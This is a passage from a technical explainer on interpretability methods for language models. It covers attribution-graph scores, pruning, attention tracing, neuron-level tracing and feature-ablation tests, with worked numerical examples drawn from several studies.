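A feature can also stay active after its traced sources are removed. In this example, ablating all the earlier features and changing nothing else lowers the pre-activation to 0.8. The feature switches off if its threshold is 1.0, but if the threshold is 0.6, it stays active, and most of its remaining input has no interpretable source. The edges are the same in both cases, so predicting the result of an ablation also requires knowing the threshold.

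### Two scores for a whole graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full definitions. To compute either score, one first converts each node's incoming edges to shares by dividing their absolute values by the sum of those absolute values, so that the shares add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The influence B(t,v) of a node v on the output logit t is the total strength of all paths from v to t.

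The replacement score is the total influence of the token embeddings:

Replacement score = Σ_e B(t,e), summed over all embeddings e

Every path traced back from the logit ends at an embedding or an error node, and the influences of these endpoints add up to 1. The replacement score is therefore the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output entirely through features or direct connections.

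The graph completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs separately:

Graph completeness score = Σ_v B(t,v) f_v / Σ_v B(t,v)

Here f_v is the share of v's input that does not come from error nodes. The sums cover all features and the logit, which has a weight of 1. A node whose input comes mostly from features raises this score even if those features depend on error nodes further upstream.

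Suppose the feature from the worked example (F) supplies 80 percent of the logit's input, and error nodes supply the rest. A single earlier feature (G) supplies the 1.2 that F receives from features. G gets 90 percent of its input from embeddings and 10 percent from error nodes.

| Node | Influence on the logit | Share of input not from error nodes | Influence entering from error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
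| Logit | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| F | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| G | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The graph completeness score is 0.80, the average of the third column weighted by the second. Error nodes account for a total influence of 0.45, so the replacement score is only 0.55.

The two definitions imply that the influence of error nodes, which is 1 minus the replacement score, equals the average number of steps from the logit back to the end of a path times (1 minus the graph completeness score). This average is the sum of the second column, here 2.28. The replacement score can therefore never exceed the graph completeness score, and the gap widens as paths get longer. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", *Circuit Tracing* reports similar graph completeness scores for the CLT and the per-layer transcoders, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement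 scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

Zhuo and colleagues compared four ways of training CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. The methods differ in how they limit the number of active features. JumpReLU uses a penalty. Per-Layer TopK keeps the ten strongest features in each layer, and Cross-Layer TopK, the team's own method, keeps the 360 strongest across all layers. Cross-Layer BatchTopK selects features across a whole batch of tokens during training and uses fixed thresholds afterwards. The scores are averages over the same 100 prompts.

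| Method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

With Cross-Layer TopK, about 10 percent of the input to an influential node came from error nodes. Over paths of about four steps, the error nodes' share added up to 38 percent of the influence on the output.

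JumpReLU reconstructed the MLP outputs least accurately but came second on both scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give the graph more paths that avoid error nodes. Allowing more features can therefore raise the scores, but it makes the graph harder to read. Comparing two CLTs is informative only if they use similar numbers of features.

The averages also don't show how much the error varies by layer. With Per-Layer TopK, the unexplained variance was about 5 to 12 percent in the first few layers but more than 40 percent in layers 15 to 19. Cross-Layer TopK assigned more features to these later layers but reduced their unexplained variance by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. A graph may therefore be weakest in the middle of the network, where Ameisen and colleagues found the more abstract features.

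The choice of prompts limits what the scores cover. Zhuo and colleagues kept a prompt only if the model predicted the next token correctly but not too easily, and that token was rare and had not appeared earlier in the prompt. This excludes simple copying from the context, which depends heavily on attention.

Because the scores use absolute values, contributions that cancel can make a node look better explained. Suppose the 1.2 in the worked example is the sum of contributions of 1.8 from one feature and −0.6 from another, while the embeddings and errors are single nodes. The absolute values then sum to 3.2, of which 2.7 comes from nodes other than errors. The non-error share rises from 75 to 84 percent, although the error node still supplies a quarter of the target feature's actual input.

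The graph completeness score does not measure completeness the way an ablation test does, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that removing the graph's features would remove 90 percent of the behaviour.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph before interpreting it. They rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the highest-ranking ones that together account for 80 percent of the total. They then recompute the influences and keep the strongest edges that together account for 98 percent of the total. The team chose both thresholds by hand as a compromise between coverage and readability.

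Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500, while the behaviour explained falls by about 20 percent. To measure the loss, the researchers treat the removed nodes as error nodes and recompute the graph completeness score. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", different node thresholds gave these results:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Graph completeness score |
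|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

An analyst can recover what pruning removes from a graph by raising the threshold and looking at more nodes, but this does not recover what is lost to reconstruction errors. Pruning is most likely to remove features that are weak individually but matter together. If 100 features each supply 0.2 percent of the influence, they account for a fifth of it together, and the default threshold may exclude them all.

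The diagrams that accompany most explanations are simpler still. Ameisen and colleagues group features with similar roles by hand and draw only the groups they consider most interesting. They deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain. The diagrams often leave out features that are necessary but uninformative, such as those that identify a prompt as a maths problem. A score for the full or pruned graph therefore does not apply to its diagram.

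### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph shows what information attention heads move between tokens, but not why the heads attend to those tokens. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main effect is on the attention patterns, which the graph treats as given.

For some prompts, this omits the most important step. One example is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Language models commonly complete such text with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it does not show that the model attends to "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt".

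Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Asked when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "(B) 1945". In the graph, the answer traced back to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but the graph did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The team manually found three features that were active on correct answers, and interventions confirmed that they mattered. The team could only guess how these features directed attention to the right option.

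This omission does not lower the graph scores. With attention frozen, the information copied from "Sally" counts as fully explained if it comes from features or embeddings. The graph can therefore score highly on a prompt while explaining almost nothing of interest about it.

To trace attention itself, one has to explain the attention scores. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it may attend to, and their dot product determines how strongly it attends. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, describes a way to do this in GPT-2. One transcoder represents the queries as a sum of features, and another does the same for the keys. The reconstructed score is

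S = q̂ · k̂ / 8

where q̂ and k̂ are the reconstructed query and key vectors, and 8 is a scaling constant. If one multiplies out the product, every pair of an active query feature and an active key feature contributes one term. For "Aunt Sally", a large term might link a query feature for "the current word is Aunt" with a key feature for "the previous word was Aunt", which would supply the missing step.

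This is harder to interpret than an ordinary edge because it involves so many feature pairs. With about 10 to 20 active features on each side, a single head has 100 to 400 pairs for every two tokens. Ameisen and colleagues anticipated this growth and pointed out that several heads may perform one function together, which would make the explanation of any single head misleading. The transcoders for queries and keys also leave reconstruction errors, so the graph remains incomplete even though they extend it into attention.

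### Error nodes and inactive features

The model computes an error node's content from earlier activations, so the path continues further back in the model. The graph stops at the error node, which makes it look like a source, because no feature describes the missing part.

Error nodes sometimes hide nearly all of a pathway. Ameisen and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitalisation. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Features related to refusal were active where the answer began, but the researchers could not trace them to anything in the request. The CLT's training data probably contained little text of this kind. Dictionaries are likely to fail in the same way on other unusual inputs, so their average score on ordinary text may be a poor guide to how well they work on the prompts that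 matter most in a safety investigation.

The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but an ordinary graph does not include them.

The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active on only one of the two. They also suggest searching for inactive features that a single ablation would switch on. Such features matter for any test of a pathway because they can change the result of an ablation even though they were not in the original graph.

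### Tracing the model's own neurons

Tracing neurons instead of learned features avoids reconstruction errors in the MLP blocks and requires no additional training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT takes about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for Gemma 2 2B, and 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B with a larger dictionary and more data. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, argues more generally that a learned decomposition approximates the network, and that researchers who study the decomposition tend to ignore the original network.

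Arora and colleagues trace neurons with a method called RelP, the same one with which about 200 neurons sufficed for subject-verb agreement. To score a neuron without a second prompt for comparison, they multiply its activation by the gradient of the output:

Attribution(v) = a_v · ∂m/∂a_v

Here a_v is the activation of neuron v, and m is the quantity to explain, such as a logit. The gradient ∂m/∂a_v is the rate at which m changes with a_v. The researchers compute it in a single backward pass, treating nonlinear operations as linear. They freeze the normalisation denominators, the attention patterns and the nonlinear factor inside each neuron. Where the model multiplies two varying quantities, they halve the gradient so the total attribution stays the same from layer to layer.

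The weight of the edge between two neurons is the first neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of the second neuron's activation with respect to it. Stopping the gradient at the MLP blocks in between limits the weight to direct effects, as in a CLT graph. This worked better than including indirect effects. Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores, the researchers kept about 100,000 edges and preserved more than 80 percent of the model's preference for the correct verb form.

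Arora and colleagues also tested whether neurons lead to an explanation similar to a CLT's. Anthropic had used a CLT to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution for the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They picked 23 with informative descriptions, which formed groups for Dallas, Texas, Austin, states, capitals and naming a capital. Strengthening or weakening any group except "states" changed the model's answer in the expected way.

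The team also varied the activation of one neuron from the group for naming a capital, across 50 similar questions. In most of them, this could change the answer from the capital to the state, which is good evidence that the neuron contributes to the last step. The six groups leave out more than 200 of the 257 neurons, so they provide little evidence about completeness. Arora and colleagues list the number of neurons as a limitation and call for better ways to group and describe them.

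*Circuit Tracing* had earlier reported that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders scored better than neurons on every measure, but it set all neurons below a certain activation to zero. Arora and colleagues object that this does not test the same tracing method with all the neurons in place.

How much such a cut-off increases error may depend on the model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, separately for each input, and the model's prediction error on text rose by only 2.9 percent. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its MLP units. If the result holds more widely, an analyst could ignore most neurons on a given prompt and still account for most of what the MLP blocks contribute.

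Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, address three common objections to using neurons for interpretability. The first is polysemanticity, which they address by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the name "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

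The second objection is that representations change between layers, which makes it hard to relate neurons in different layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron's contribution as its activation multiplied by one fixed vector. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers for Part 1, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This result also supports comparing directions between layers, as a flow graph does, but a feature may still read a different direction from the one it writes.

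Tracing neurons removes the error nodes for MLP blocks, but Arora and colleagues freeze attention just as Ameisen and colleagues do. Their graphs therefore also don't show why the model attends to a particular token, even when that is the main question.

The third objection is that facts seem to be spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirm this, but find that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. If an analyst switches off a single traced neuron, the model will therefore probably still give the right answer, even if that neuron contributes to it.

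## Testing a pathway by switching off upstream features

Comparing directions and computing attributions both produce a list of candidate sources for a feature. An analyst can test whether the feature depends on these candidates by removing them while the model runs and checking whether the feature switches off.

### The procedure

1. Choose a target feature and a token on which it is active, and record its activation.
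2. List the predecessors that the tracing method names, and keep those that are active on this text. Removing an inactive feature changes nothing.
3. Remove one predecessor, run the rest of the model again and record the target's new activation. Restore the predecessor and do the same with the next one.
4. Remove the predecessors jointly. With three predecessors, all the pairs and the full set take only four more runs.
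5. Repeat the removals with control features that are about as strong as the predecessors but that the method did not name.
6. Repeat everything for many tokens and texts.

The controls are necessary because any large edit can put the model in a state that rarely occurs in normal use, and the target may switch off for that reason alone. The test supports the tracing method only if the named predecessors have a clearly larger effect than the controls.

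Joint removal is necessary because features have thresholds. Suppose a target with a JumpReLU threshold of 1.0 receives 1.2 from a residual predecessor, 0.9 from an MLP predecessor and 0.3 from untraced sources. The activation change is 1 minus the ratio of the new activation to the old one, so it is 0 if the activation stays the same and 1 if the target switches off. The last two columns show the same target with 1.1 from untraced sources, and everything else in the model stays fixed.

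| Removed | Input left (0.3 untraced) | Activation change | Input left (1.1 untraced) | Activation change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Residual predecessor | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.375 |
| MLP predecessor | 1.5 | 0.375 | 2.3 | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.3 (off) | 1 | 1.1 (still on) | 0.66 |

If untraced sources contribute 0.3 to the target's input, removing either predecessor alone does not switch the target off, even though the two together supply most of its input. If untraced sources contribute 1.1, removing both predecessors still leaves the target on, because the untraced input alone exceeds the threshold.

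While the target stays on, the activation change equals the share of the target's input that the removed sources supplied. When the target switches off, the activation change is 1, which overstates that share (0.875 in the first case). An analyst can avoid this error by also recording the target's input before the threshold is applied.

### Removing predecessors in Gemma 2 2B

Laptev and colleagues ran such a test on 35 texts from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They picked five random tokens from each text and sampled up to 25 active residual features per token after each of layers 6, 12 and 18. This gave 13,106 features, just short of the possible 13,125. If a feature had at least one active predecessor, they edited the vector that contained the predecessor, on that one token only:

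h ← h + (r − 1) · Σ a_i v_i

Here a_i is the activation of predecessor i, v_i is its decoder direction, and r is a rescaling coefficient. Setting r to 0 removes the predecessors, and values above 1 strengthen them. Each trial covers a single layer, so it tests one link of a flow graph, not a chain across many layers.

The team compared four ways of choosing what to remove at each point: the most similar feature, the five most similar features together, one of these five at random, and the partner from the earlier one-to-one pairing. For each method, they computed the activation change and a success rate, which is the number of targets that switched off divided by the number that had an active predecessor.

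Removing the most similar feature was much better at switching the target off than removing a random one of the top five, so the ranking by cosine similarity is informative. This comparison does not replace a control with unrelated features, because the second or fifth match may also be a real source. The experiment therefore does not measure how often removing any strong feature would have switched the target off.

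In most cases, the target switched off only after the team removed all its active predecessors. Removing one predecessor lowered the target's activation more when no other predecessor was active. Both results fit the threshold example with 0.3 untraced.

The predecessors were not independent of one another. Some targets had active predecessors in both the residual stream and the MLP or attention output. When the team removed only the residual predecessor, the other predecessor switched off about as often as the target did. The attention and MLP blocks take the edited vector as input, so removing a residual feature can also remove what a block would have computed from it.

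Even switching off all of a target feature's predecessors often failed to switch off the target. In many cases, the target was as likely to end up in the "From nowhere" group, active without any active predecessor, as to switch off. The target also stays active in the threshold example with 1.1 untraced. Laptev and colleagues suggest that the missing causes may include other tokens, features, modules and layers.

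The success rate also excludes features that had no active predecessor, which were the largest group in the team's earlier test of co-activation. If half of all features had an active predecessor and removal switched off 60 percent of those, removing the traced sources would switch off only 30 percent of all features.

After Laptev and colleagues removed an MLP predecessor, some targets gained a new predecessor in the attention output of the same layer. Attention runs before the MLP in Gemma 2, so the edit cannot have caused this. They regard it as sporadic behaviour of the model, but it seems more likely that small numerical differences between runs pushed some features across their thresholds.

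The team also varied r and found that the activation change grew nonlinearly as they weakened the predecessors. They interpret this as a sign that other causal routes still carry the information, but a threshold alone produces such a curve. If r scales both predecessors in the first threshold example, the target's input is 2.1r + 0.3. The activation change rises steadily to 0.58 as r falls to one third, and then jumps to 1. The nonlinear response is therefore weak evidence of hidden routes, much weaker than targets that stay active after full removal.

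### Choices that change the result

#### The value that replaces the feature

Setting a feature to zero often has little effect on a model's output, so many researchers multiply its activation by a negative number instead. Ameisen and colleagues used a factor of −1 in most of their inhibition experiments, but inhibiting a feature that promotes "A" as the second letter of the acronym "DAG" had a noticeable effect only at a factor of −5. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) likewise found that zero ablation was ineffective for removing knowledge and that negative scaling was necessary.

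Multiplying a feature by a negative factor reverses its sign, which can change the target more than removing the feature would. In the first threshold example, multiplying the MLP predecessor by −1 lowers the target's input from 2.4 to 0.6 and switches the target off, although the target stays on when the predecessor is absent. This shows that the predecessor can influence the target, but not that the target depends on it to stay on. Analysts who use negative factors should therefore report them and add a run with a factor of zero.

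#### The reconstruction error

Laptev and colleagues subtract a feature's direction from the activation, which leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. One can instead replace the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, minus the feature. This also deletes the error, so the target may switch off because of the missing error rather than the missing feature. The comparison run then needs the same replacement with the feature left in.

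If the error stays in place, anything it contains continues to reach the target. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes the error as invisible to any manipulation of features, and uses the following measure as a bound on what an analysis of SAE features can establish:

Fidelity = 1 − ‖ĥ − h‖ / ‖h‖

The vertical bars stand for the length of a vector. An error 30 percent as long as the activation gives a fidelity of 0.7. The squared length of that error is 9 percent of the activation's squared length, so a reconstruction can look better when the analyst reports squared error.

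Fidelity describes the whole vector, but the target depends only on the vector's component along one direction, w, so an error of a given size could supply most of the target's input or none of it. The analyst can calculate the error's contribution directly for the links that Laptev and colleagues tested. The residual stream is a sum, so the SAEs at the three source points split it exactly into feature contributions, fixed offsets and errors. The dot product of w with each piece shows how much of the "untraced" input comes from features that the method overlooked and how much comes from errors.

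#### The tokens edited

Removing a feature on one token leaves it intact on all the others. If an earlier token carries the same information, attention can copy it back to the target's token. Removing the feature from every token prevents this, but it disturbs the network more and needs equally large controls. Running both versions helps show how much the target depends on other tokens.

#### Whether later parts recompute

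After an edit, an analyst can let later blocks recompute or hold their outputs at the original values. Suppose that in the first threshold example, 0.5 of the MLP's 0.9 depends on the residual predecessor. If the MLP output is held fixed, removing the residual predecessor leaves the target with an input of 1.2, and it stays on. If the MLP recomputes, the target's input falls to 0.7 and it switches off.

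Recomputation can also keep the target active, because later parts of the network sometimes compensate for what is missing (self-repair). Holding those parts fixed measures an upstream feature's direct effect, and letting them respond measures its total effect. If the target stays active only when later parts can respond, that suggests compensation, whereas a target that stays active in both cases has enough input from elsewhere.

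### Constrained and iterative patching

Features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) are harder to remove because each one writes to several layers. Subtracting a feature's contribution at each layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice. For example, subtracting it at layer 2 may already change the MLP block's output at layer 3, and the subtraction at layer 3 then adds to that change.

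Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method called constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and use the original run to calculate what the MLP outputs in this range would be if only the chosen feature changed. They then fix the MLP outputs at these values and run the model normally from the end of the range. The attention patterns stay as they were in the original run. The edit can therefore affect the layers inside the range only through the fixed MLP outputs.

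The choice of range affects the size of the measured effect. In the acronym example, features for the word "Analytics" act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond that promote parts of "DAG". If the range includes those later layers, the fixed MLP outputs stop the later features from passing on the change, so the effect on the output shrinks. For each group of features in this example, the researchers used the end layer that gave the largest effect. This makes a link easier to confirm, but it also means the measured effects are best cases rather than typical ones.

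Iterative patching recomputes the CLT features layer by layer, so features inside the range can respond to the edit. If the edit weakens one feature, the features after it weaken too. This captures more of the total effect, but errors can accumulate because each step encodes and decodes the activations again. The many indirect changes also make it harder to test a single link. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking attribution graphs.

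Some links will pass this test almost automatically because, with frozen attention, a feature's direct effect on another feature's input follows from the same linear weights that the researchers used to draw the link. If the patching range ends at the layer where the target feature takes its input from the residual stream, agreement is guaranteed. Testing longer paths is more informative. If feature A drives B and B drives C, removing A should lower B in any case, so the test is whether C also falls.

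Researchers tested such a path in Claude 3.5 Haiku using the sum 36 + 59. The attribution graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. As the graph predicted, inhibiting the features for either last digit suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. When they inhibited the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

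Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, applying each ablation across the feature's own layer and the next two. They compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the measured effect of the ablation, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Some of this correlation is expected because direct links are nearly certain to agree with the measured effects. The result supports the graph as a ranking of how strongly its features affect one another, but provides less evidence about sources missing from the graph, such as those inside error nodes.

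### Removing features from several layers at once

A flow graph shows related features in many layers, and an analyst can weaken them all together. Laptev and colleagues tested this on a theme they called "Scientific concepts and entities". They began with ten features from layers 3 to 24, for subjects such as gravity, dark matter and quantum theory. They built flow graphs from these and selected the features whose descriptions fit the theme.

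Gemma 2 2B then continued a single prompt, "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is", for up to 96 tokens. GPT-4o mini rated each text from 0 to 5 for coherence and for presence of the theme. The overall score was high if the text was coherent and avoided the theme. Weakening the selected features in a layer and all earlier layers gave better scores than weakening those in one layer. Both methods did better than weakening only the ten initial features, and their results depended less on the strength of the edit.

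The evaluation used only one theme, one prompt and one automated judge, and the researchers chose the features by hand. The comparison with the ten initial features also does not show whether the flow graph found the right features or whether editing more features has more effect. Removing an equally large set of unrelated features from the same layers would help to distinguish these explanations.

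The team also tried adding themes instead of removing them. For anger, mental health, weddings and religion, editing several layers usually strengthened the theme but could make the text less coherent. In a smaller experiment on research methods, the best results came from layer 5, which contained none of the initial features. This suggests that flow graphs can help find useful places to intervene, although the team had not properly tuned the settings.

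#### Counting the same information twice

Editing several layers can subtract the same feature more than once, even with ordinary SAEs. Suppose a feature with an activation of 5 has the same direction in the dictionaries of three successive layers. Subtracting it at the first layer removes it from the residual stream. If the analyst subtracts the original 5 again at the second and third layers, the stream ends up at −10 along that direction. Measuring the activation again after each edit prevents this, but the effects of removing the feature at each layer separately still do not add up to the effect of removing it at all three.

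Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, try to remove this overlap when they train the dictionaries. They first fit a matrix A and a vector c that predict a later layer's activation from an earlier one. They then train the later SAE only on the part that this prediction misses:

r = h_later − (A h_earlier + c)

The SAE for the later layer therefore does not have to learn the information that carries over. To test whether this makes the layers more independent, the researchers replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction error rose. They compared the rise when activations in all layers were replaced together with the sum of the rises when each layer was replaced alone, and called the difference "overinteraction". A value of zero means the effects are additive.

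In Pythia-1.4B, ordinary SAEs at four layers had large negative overinteraction, meaning that replacing all four layers together did much less damage than the single-layer results predicted. The new SAEs' overinteraction was much closer to zero when they used at least 80 features per token. In Gemma-2-9B, replacing four to seven layers raised the prediction error by 0.74 to 1.09 with the new SAEs, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary ones.

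Removing particular features gave mixed results. In one test, the researchers ablated features related to a concept and checked whether this affected only the matching classifier. The new SAEs usually did better when the researchers ablated features in every selected layer. In another test, the researchers tried to remove a misleading clue without harming the classifier's main task, and ordinary SAEs usually did better. With 160 active features per token and ablations in all four layers of Pythia, the average scores were −0.013 for ordinary SAEs and −0.124 for the new ones. Poduval and colleagues conclude that joint ablation of the new features can also remove useful information. Reducing overlap between layers makes joint edits more predictable, but it does not ensure that they remove only what the analyst intended.

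### Removing every feature in a layer

The tests described so far start with sources that a tracing method has identified. An analyst can also ablate features one by one and record every downstream change, which can reveal sources that no tracing method has identified.

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated 120 features in Geneformer, a transformer that processes the genes active in a cell as tokens. The features came from four layers, 30 from each, and were tested in 200 cells. Kendiukhov counted a link if the average change in a downstream feature was more than half a standard deviation and sufficiently consistent across cells. This gave 52,116 links. Some spanned 17 layers, and ablating a feature in layer 0 affected an average of 58 features in layer 17.

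In 80.1 percent of the links, the downstream feature became weaker after the ablation. The source had therefore been supporting it, although Kendiukhov calls these links "inhibitory". In the remaining fifth, the downstream feature became stronger, so the source had been suppressing it, directly or indirectly.

The 30 features per layer all had clear biological descriptions. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (March 2026), Kendiukhov instead ablated all 4,065 features in layer 5 that were active often enough to test. Kendiukhov ran each ablation on 20 cells and measured the effects at layers 6, 11 and 17. The experiment took 17.7 hours on a laptop.

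The ablations produced 1,393,850 links, an average of 343 per ablated feature. The three downstream dictionaries together contain 13,824 features, so each downstream feature has about 100 sources in layer 5 on average. A chain with one predecessor per layer would include at most one of them. Some of the weaker links may be due to chance, because about 56 million pairs were tested on so few cells. But the true number of links would have to be far smaller for a single chain to be nearly complete.

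Kendiukhov describes the result as a 27-fold increase over the earlier study and attributes that study's 52,116 links to 30 features. According to the earlier paper, those links came from 120 features in four layers. The studies also used different numbers of cells and downstream layers, so the factor of 27 does not measure how much the selective approach missed.

Of the 20 features with the most links, 8 had no biological description, so an analyst who selected features for their descriptions would have missed them. That is 40 percent of the group, slightly below the 46 percent of all tested features that had no description. Whether a source feature had a readable description did not indicate how many later features depended on it.

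#### Do joint effects add up?

Kendiukhov also ablated pairs and triplets of features from layers 0, 5 and 11, chosen mostly for having related biological descriptions, and measured the effects at layer 17. For three features, the comparison is

R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. R is 1 if the effects add up. It averaged 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets from the same biological process, and the third feature usually added very little once the other two were gone.

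Kendiukhov concludes that the model is highly redundant. The redundancy here is overlapping information rather than backups. If two sources can replace each other, removing either one does little and removing both does a great deal, so the ratio is above 1. A ratio below 1 would be expected if the features form a chain, because removing the first feature already removes much of what the later ones contribute. This explanation is plausible because the triplets combine features from three different layers. The low ratios therefore do not conflict with the finding of Laptev and colleagues that a target often switches off only when all its predecessors are gone.

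### Choosing which behaviour to measure

A removal test can give opposite results depending on what the analyst measures. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026) reports that ablating a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's production of French. The ablation did not impair the model's comprehension of French or its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

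This one feature seems to account for the French that the model writes, but removing it seems to have almost no effect on whether the model understands a French sentence. The study concludes that such interventions change what a model tends to say without removing its knowledge. A pathway that passes a removal test for French output therefore provides no evidence about how the model understands French. Similarly, a developer who wanted to remove a dangerous capability could not conclude that it was gone just because the model had stopped displaying it.

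## Why a downstream feature survives or returns

When Laptev and colleagues removed every traced predecessor of a feature in Gemma 2 2B, the feature often stayed active. Reactivation means that a downstream feature is active after the analyst ablates its traced source, whatever the cause. It has at least four possible causes. The target may have untraced inputs, or the edit may have removed only part of the upstream signal. Normalisation may have enlarged the remaining inputs. Later parts of the network may also have produced a different output than they do in the intact model.

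| Cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Untraced inputs | The target stays on whether or not later parts can respond, even after a more thorough removal of the source |
| Incomplete removal | The target switches off once the analyst also removes near-duplicates of the source, or the reconstruction error at the same point |
| Rescaling by normalisation | The target switches off when the normalisation denominators keep their original values |
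| Later parts changing their output | The target switches off when later attention and MLP blocks keep their original outputs |

Untraced inputs and leftover signal are present in the intact model, so finding them means the pathway was incomplete. Rescaling and changed outputs arise only after the edit. These causes can combine, and if a target is close to its threshold, a small contribution from any of them is enough to activate it.

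Recording the target's input after every layer helps locate the cause. The residual stream is a running sum, so its dot product with the direction the target reads is a running total of the target's input. If an edit at layer 10 lowers this total and layer 12 raises it again, one of layer 12's blocks restored the signal. If the total never falls far, other sources carried the signal all along.

### Signal that the edit leaves behind

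A dictionary can divide one concept among several features. For example, a London signal of strength 5 might consist of a general London feature with activation 3 and a feature for London in news reports with activation 2, both pointing in nearly the same direction. Removing the general feature leaves two fifths of the signal. If a flow graph keeps only the best match at each point, an analyst using it is likely to remove only one of the features.

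SAEs trained from different random starts divide concepts differently, so the effect of removing "the same" feature can depend on the dictionary. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured this in two vision encoders, networks that turn images into vectors. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs on the same layer, removed a feature found by one SAE, and separately removed its closest match from another. The two removals were compared by their effects on the encoder's output:

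ε = Σ ‖δ_match − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the change in the output after removing the original feature, δ_match is the change after removing its match, and the sums run over a set of images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25, so the difference between the two effects was at most half as large as the original effect. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random directions.

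Matched features may still be active on different parts of an image. If one calculates the same error for what the features add at the edited layer, it equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between their directions, ρ is the cosine between their activations across all the image parts, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.95, r = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the error is 0.48, nearly twice the limit. This cheaper measure wrongly predicted the result of the full test for at most 1.3 percent of pairs in the main comparison. Language models may give different figures, but the lesson for an ablation test is simple. A target that survives the removal of a feature from one dictionary may switch off when the analyst uses another.

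#### Signal in the reconstruction error

The reconstruction error can also contain the upstream signal. A preliminary experiment on Gemma 2 2B tested this on sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". The researchers replaced the last token's residual-stream SAE errors with their average values in all but the last two layers. Performance fell to 0.13 on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is a model with every feature and error averaged.

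The researchers then left the errors ablated but restored about 25 features in each of layers 18 and 19 to their original values, which brought performance back to roughly 0.75 to 0.9. Much of what the errors contribute to this task therefore seems to pass through later features that the SAEs do capture. A flow graph would miss the earlier part of this route, so a feature in layer 18 could appear to have no source.

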